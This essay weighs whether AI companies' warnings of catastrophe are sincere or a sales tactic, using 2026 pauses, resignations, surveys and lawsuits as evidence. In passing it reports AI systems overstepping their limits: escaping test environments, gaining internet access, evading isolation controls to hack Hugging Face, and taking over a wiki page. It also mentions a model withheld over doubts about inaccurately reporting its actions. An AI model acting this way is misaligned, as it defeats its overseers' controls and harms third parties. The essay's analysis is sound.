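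AI may also improve more at tasks that are easy to check. Developers can train a model on problems whose answers a computer can grade, and let it practise millions of times, but this is harder with tasks that need an expert's judgement. That fits Epoch's finding that models did better at coding and data analysis than at designing experiments. A correct claim about mathematics is therefore only weak evidence for a claim about accountancy. If Ledgerwell's chief executive pointed to the Riemann hypothesis as proof that her software could replace junior accountants, investors should ask for a test on real accounts.

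### Who pays the testers

Developers pay for most of the tests they announce, and they choose which results to publish. Outside testers also depend on others for money or access. Public and academic funders supported Cheetham and Seshadri's research. METR doesn't take payment from AI companies for its evaluations, though companies have given it free access to their models. Epoch took OpenAI's money for FrontierMath, but this evidently didn't stop it from publishing the low score for the released version of o3.

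Secrecy makes it harder to judge whether a tester is independent. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) examines organisations that hide some or all of their testing process, including Scale AI, which also sells training data to AI developers and so may be ranking its own customers. Keeping the questions secret keeps developers from training their models on them, but it also prevents outsiders from finding mistakes, which seem to be common. When Epoch reviewed eight benchmarks in October 2026, it verified one, found three flawed and lacked the information to judge the other four.

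Testers can also benefit from finding faults. Toloka's report on "blind spots" advertises the testing the company sells, just as a developer's high score advertises its model. Researchers could measure the effect of such interests, much as Cochrane did for drug trials, by comparing developers' and outsiders' scores for the same model on the same benchmark.

Thais points out that outsiders often have less money and access than the companies whose claims they check. They can still influence those companies. In the *Gender Shades* study, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested commercial facial recognition systems and found racial and gender bias. Thais credits the study with pushing the companies to make their systems safer.

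## Are warnings of danger a form of promotion?

Unlike a model's ability to solve a problem, the risk that AI will one day escape human control cannot yet be tested. People who doubt warnings about that risk therefore tend to look at who is giving them. Swenson (2026) recalls in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* that Amodei, who sells AI, sees a one in four chance that its future goes "really, really badly". Many critics think the warning is part of how he markets AI.

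### The argument step by step

1. A company that calls its product catastrophically dangerous is also calling it powerful.
2. Powerful technology attracts investors, customers and recruits.
3. Fear leads governments to write rules that large companies can afford more easily than small ones.
4. Companies therefore gain from sounding the alarm, and listeners should discount what they say.

Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, sums up the opening steps in a joke: "If AI can wipe out civilization, it can surely handle some work emails". Some dangers do help sell a product. An arms maker, for example, wants buyers to know that its missiles kill. But safety researchers worry most that an AI system will stop following instructions, and few buyers want that. If Ledgerwell, the invented accounting company, warned clients that its software might move their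 money without permission, they would go elsewhere.

Serazio, who teaches communication at Boston College, has studied more than seventy AI commercials and found themes such as entrepreneurial empowerment and efficiency. Warnings of extinction apparently do little to sell subscriptions. If they work as promotion, they probably work on investors, who may care more about what the technology could become than about how the current version behaves. An event study could test this by measuring how Anthropic's shares move when its leaders issue a warning.

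The part of the argument about rules depends on regulatory capture, in which regulation meant to protect the public ends up serving the industry. Suppose a safety law costs every developer $20 million a year. That is 0.03% of OpenAI's annual revenue of about $70 billion, but 20% of the revenue of a start-up that takes in $100 million.

Companies don't always behave as this step predicts. In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill requiring safety plans for models that cost more than $100 million to train. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, Anthropic gave it qualified support after winning amendments, and the governor vetoed it. OpenAI said it preferred federal rules. A company can favour regulation in general and still oppose each bill that would bind it.

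OpenAI's recent proposals offer evidence on both sides. *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* proposes that governments impose security duties on developers, on businesses that host or deploy models, and on users. The duties on hosts could burden small firms that offer cheap open-weight models. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes requiring structured safety documentation before a developer continues any frontier run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. That requirement would fall on OpenAI and a few large rivals, so it would do little to keep out small ones.

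### From GPT-2 to "criti-hype"

The suspicion that warnings of danger are a form of promotion goes back at least to February 2019, when OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write several fairly coherent paragraphs. The company held back the full version, saying people might use it for fake news, spam and impersonation, and released progressively larger versions instead. Headlines described an AI too dangerous to release. Some researchers accused OpenAI of seeking publicity, and others complained that they couldn't check its claims. In August, two researchers from Brown University reproduced the full model. OpenAI released its full version in November and said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

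OpenAI did attract investment after its warning about GPT-2, creating a profit-making arm in March 2019 and receiving $1 billion from Microsoft in July. But GPT-2 was also much more fluent than earlier models, and Microsoft's engineers could see that for themselves. The warning was premature for GPT-2, although people have since used its successors in all three of the harmful ways OpenAI named.

In 2021 Lee Vinsel, who studies technology at Virginia Tech, coined the word "criti-hype". Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), by Richard Seymour, quotes his definition, "criticism that both feeds and feeds on hype". Vinsel was mainly attacking academics and writers who accepted companies' boasts, such as claims about how well they could manipulate users, but called the result sinister instead of wonderful. Those critics had no product to sell. He complained that they hadn't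 checked whether the technology worked, which one can establish without knowing anyone's motives.

Later writers applied the term to the companies themselves. *Tech Bros Cry Wolf* (Jones, 2026) defines criti-hype as exaggerated self-criticism that promotes the power of technology. This definition depends on motive, or at least on who benefits, so it is harder to check than Vinsel's.

In *The Myth of AGI*, Hanna and Bender (2025) argue that promises of abundance and fears of extinction both make an ill-defined idea seem awe-inspiring. They advise asking which social or political problems someone wants to hide when that person talks about the promise or threat of AGI. They also say that promises of AGI helped motivate a proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws. Jones, by contrast, suspects that companies call for regulation to hinder rivals. Both could be right, since different companies want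 different laws. But if supporting regulation and opposing it both count as proof of self-interest, no position a company takes could count as evidence against it.

By autumn 2026, the suspicion that warnings of danger were marketing was common enough for SMC Spain's *Artificial intelligence, its ‘superpowers’ and the doomsday narrative* (2026) to report on a briefing about it. Critics disagree about motives. *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World* (Marx, 2026) presents stories of rogue agents as a way to get press coverage and impress investors. Seymour doesn't doubt the speakers' good faith, and Serazio calls the warnings part of the sales pitch, "intentional or not".

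### What each explanation predicts

| If warnings are mainly… | Before the speaker had a stake | In private | People with no stake | When warning becomes expensive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A sales tactic | Little concern | Calmer than in public | Mostly unworried | The warnings stop |
| A sincere belief that also pays | Perhaps some concern | About the same as in public | Less worried | They continue for a while |
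| A response to evidence | Concern once the evidence appears | About the same as in public | Similarly worried, if they know the evidence | They continue |

Fear of AI predates the companies now building it. In 1960 the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned that people might not be able to stop a machine whose purpose they had specified badly. In February 2015, ten months before OpenAI's launch, Altman wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival, so he and his colleagues didn't invent the fear to promote an existing product. Seymour replies that such fears were part of the justification for founding OpenAI, as a competitor to Google's DeepMind. That is a fair point, and it suggests a selection effect, in which people who were both frightened and fascinated by AI went on to run the companies.

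The evidence on private views mostly goes against the idea that warnings of danger are a sales tactic. Jacob Coxon, who did research at OpenAI and then Anthropic before resigning in September 2026, wrote that many executives and senior researchers tone down their language for the press, but that he hears them express fear privately. He is only one witness, but documents from Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI offer some support. In a 2015 email to Musk, Altman wrote that he had been thinking about whether humanity could be stopped from developing AI and had decided it almost certainly couldn't.

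Fortune (2026) reported evidence that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had taken over a German wiki page and that the company hadn't disclosed it. This suggests that not every alarming incident is good advertising, since OpenAI would otherwise have had a reason to announce this one. But Fortune also reported that OpenAI published striking details of how AI was speeding up its research alongside a warning about the dangers, the combination that critics describe.

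Some prominent people share the fear without having a company to promote. Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the risks. Paul Christiano, who helped develop the method of training AI from human feedback, left OpenAI in 2021 and two years later put the chance of an AI takeover at 22%. Neither is wholly disinterested, since Hinton's warnings have made him more famous and Christiano went on to found a non-profit that works on the problem. But they don't have the motive that critics attribute to Altman and Amodei.

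In surveys, many researchers are less worried than Amodei, but concern extends well beyond the people who profit from it. In the 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues, the median AI researcher gave a 5% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction, and more than a third gave at least 10%. Most respondents had no shares in a leading developer. O'Donovan and colleagues found that researchers at companies were more likely than other researchers to think the public worries too much about AI, the opposite of what one would expect if the industry were manufacturing fear.

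### What warnings cost in 2026

Predicting catastrophe on a podcast costs almost nothing. Economists give more weight to a costly signal, an action that would be too expensive for someone who didn't believe in the danger. Suppose a pause in training costs a company $500 million and brings publicity worth $800 million. Even a company that thought the danger imaginary would profit from pausing, so outsiders couldn't tell from the pause whether it believed in the danger. If the publicity is worth only $200 million, the company loses $300 million and must have another reason to pause, such as fear of an accident or of lawsuits.

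OpenAI slowed or paused its work several times in 2026:

- On August 7 it announced that it couldn't rule out "critical" hacking abilities in Astra, and said it would slow the model's development until it had the right safeguards, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).
- On August 18 it paused some frontier training after an unreleased model escaped its test environment, as Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported.
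- From September 20 to October 1 it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models, because a research model had gained limited internet access. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* gives an account of this pause.
- In late September it withheld a new model over concerns about whether it kept to what users had authorised and told them accurately what it had done.

In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, OpenAI describes the security work as expensive and says it delayed research. The company was also partly bound by the framework behind the Astra decision. It first published that framework in December 2023, long before it had a model that might reach the critical level, so it didn't invent the rule for the occasion. However, OpenAI wrote the rule itself and judges its own compliance.

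The pauses were also short. OpenAI began releasing Astra about a month after announcing the slowdown, while still rating Astra's hacking abilities as critical. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, points out that in September the company stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan because it was so short of computing power. A pause in training may free chips for paying customers. Around then, Altman was discussing a voluntary pause with rival developers. A joint pause would hurt OpenAI less than stopping alone, because nobody could overtake it. But OpenAI also stopped alone more than once, which is better evidence of concern than proposing a joint pause.

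Coxon's resignation is a stronger signal because he had less to gain. He left two months before any of his Anthropic equity would have vested, according to *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (Mills, 2026). He said, "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation". He had been there only four months, so his equity would probably have been worth far less than the average employee's $40 million, and shares usually vest in instalments. He also still has equity in OpenAI, and his resignation post, which has had more than 115 million views, could help him build a career as a speaker or campaigner. Even so, it seems unlikely that he was trying to promote the two companies, since he gave up equity in one and accused both of "gambling with our lives".

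Coxon's sacrifice is good evidence that he was sincere, but little evidence of how much he knew. Shultz (2026), in *The AI Industry and Its Allies Aren't Serious About Slowing Down*, asked for harder evidence of what Coxon had seen inside Anthropic. Coxon said he hadn't seen the company compromise safety to beat competitors, but feared it would under pressure.

*An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research (the effort to make AI pursue what its makers intend) at Anthropic, publicly agreed with Coxon. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%, and added that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". The high probability might impress an investor, but the lack of a plan was awkward to admit at a company known for safety, two months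 before it sold shares to the public.

Employees' views have remained uncomfortable for the companies since then. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, drew on more than two dozen sources. Many employees no longer believed that their companies' strongest internal models could be released safely, and some thought the companies should stop training new ones. People with direct knowledge feared that executives would choose profit over safety. The sources also said the unreleased models were far more powerful than the public ones, a claim that helps a company's reputation. But unreleased models bring in less revenue, so employees with shares had a reason to play down the problem. The sources were anonymous and risked little, and readers can't tell how many other employees disagreed.

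Warnings can also become evidence in court. On November 12, four non-profits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division under a California law on unfair competition, asking a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new models. Swenson reports that the complaint cites cyberattacks by AI systems and the companies' statements that the technology could destroy humanity. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) reported the lawsuit to insurance adjusters, who are unlikely to find talk of extinction attractive.

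The lawsuit can't show that earlier warnings were costly signals, because a speaker in 2023 may not have expected to be sued. Warnings that leaders repeat now will be more informative, because the leaders know that a plaintiff may quote them. The plaintiffs also need donors and attention. By relying on the companies' claims about their own technology, they come close to what Vinsel originally meant by criti-hype.

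### How critics can answer this evidence

A critic can acknowledge these costs but call them an investment. Companies spend money on a reputation for safety and hope to earn it back from cautious customers and friendly regulators. This explanation is plausible for OpenAI's pauses, and hard to rule out without knowing what the company expected to gain. It is less plausible for someone who resigned and gave up his shares.

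Critics can also accept that everyone is sincere. Seymour asks why people keep building something they think has a 10% chance of killing everyone, and answers that the risk itself is their justification, because they believe less careful people would otherwise build it first. That belief lets a worried researcher keep a lucrative job with a clear conscience, so it is a likely case of the self-persuasion that psychologists have found in experiments. Coxon made a similar criticism from the inside, saying there was sometimes "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which helped people justify pushing ahead. The criticism applies better to the decision to keep building than to the warning, since believing the risk was small would ease a researcher's conscience more.

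Another reply is that talk of extinction draws attention away from present harms, such as the copyright theft, bias and environmental damage that Jones mentions. Vinsel makes a related complaint about academics in a 2024 essay, summarised in *Start Where the Pain Is* (Critical Studies of Education & Technology). He regrets that critical researchers so often study the latest hyped technology and neglect technologies that already hurt people.

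In experiments with 10,800 people, published in 2025, the political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested whether warnings of AI catastrophe distract readers from immediate harms such as bias and misinformation. Headlines about catastrophic risks made readers more worried about catastrophe, but didn't make them less worried about the immediate harms. Such warnings could still displace other work in legislatures and foundations, because passing two laws or funding two programmes is harder than worrying about two things. That would be a reason to divide attention differently, but it has no bearing on whether the larger danger exists.

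### Who gains by calling the danger overblown

People on either side of the debate over AI regulation may have a financial motive. In 2023, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen made a version of the capture argument when he compared supporters of AI regulation to the "Baptists and bootleggers" of Prohibition, when sincere reformers and criminals who sold illegal alcohol wanted the same law. He cast AI executives who sought protection from competition as the bootleggers. But investors in start-ups gain if governments leave AI alone, and Andreessen's firm invests in companies that strict rules would burden. In 2025, the firm and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, were among the backers of Leading the Future, a political fund with more than $100 million to oppose strict AI regulation.

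Chip makers and developers of open models have similar interests. In June 2025 Huang, then running Nvidia, accused Amodei of thinking AI so frightening that only Anthropic should build it. Nvidia sells more chips if more companies build AI. In 2023 LeCun, then working for Meta, called fears of an AI takeover "preposterously ridiculous". Meta gave its models away and would have suffered from limits on doing so. Governments can have a stake too. Swenson describes President Trump as a supporter of rapid development who wants to keep the United States ahead of China and has so far encouraged companies to police themselves.

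The companies that issue warnings also gain from reassuring people. An ideal message for investors would be that AI will be frighteningly powerful in a few years and that the version on sale today is safe. The theory that warnings are promotion therefore fits a vague warning about 2030 better than it fits an admission that last month's model broke out of its test environment. The same theory is also a reason to discount a company's assurance that its new model is ready for release, the claim that worried Axios's sources.

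Commentators on both sides also have interests, though smaller ones, and ignoring everyone with something to gain would leave very little to read about AI risk. The news site Zeteo published an alarmed essay by the AI researcher Nate Soares the day before Marx's sceptical one, and sold subscriptions to readers of both. Jones wrote for Pull the Plug, a British campaign that collects donations. Hanna and Bender's essay recommends their own book on AI hype.

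### What a motive can settle

A warning or forecast from someone with a stake in the matter may deserve little weight, but that does not make it evidence for the opposite. Critics who distrust a warning therefore need a separate reason to dismiss the danger.

Seymour also gives an argument against the warnings that doesn't depend on whether the companies have shares to sell. He argues that a language model has no more goals of its own than a thermostat, so it can't develop new ones such as avoiding being switched off. This is a claim about how models behave, and the incidents of 2026 bear on it. According to OpenAI, its agents got around the controls meant to isolate them during a hacking test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, which nobody had told them to target. The attack shows that a system can take harmful steps its makers didn't choose, whether or not we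 say it has goals. It doesn't show that the agents wanted to survive or gain power, because they had been given a hacking task and were running with reduced safeguards.

The attack is also better evidence than any executive's probability estimate, because outsiders can examine it. It supports the claim that current AI agents can hack and are hard to contain. It gives much weaker support to Hubinger's estimate that AI has more than a 10% chance of killing everyone within a decade, because that risk depends on how capable future systems become and whether researchers learn to control them.

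The Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out* includes responses from several British academics to OpenAI's decision to withhold a model in September. Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, thought the decision was obviously right and compared it to holding back a car whose brakes sometimes fail. Fazl Barez of Oxford also welcomed it, but said such choices shouldn't depend only on a company's voluntary process. He wanted independent evaluators, used in a way that wouldn't let companies capture regulation for their own benefit.
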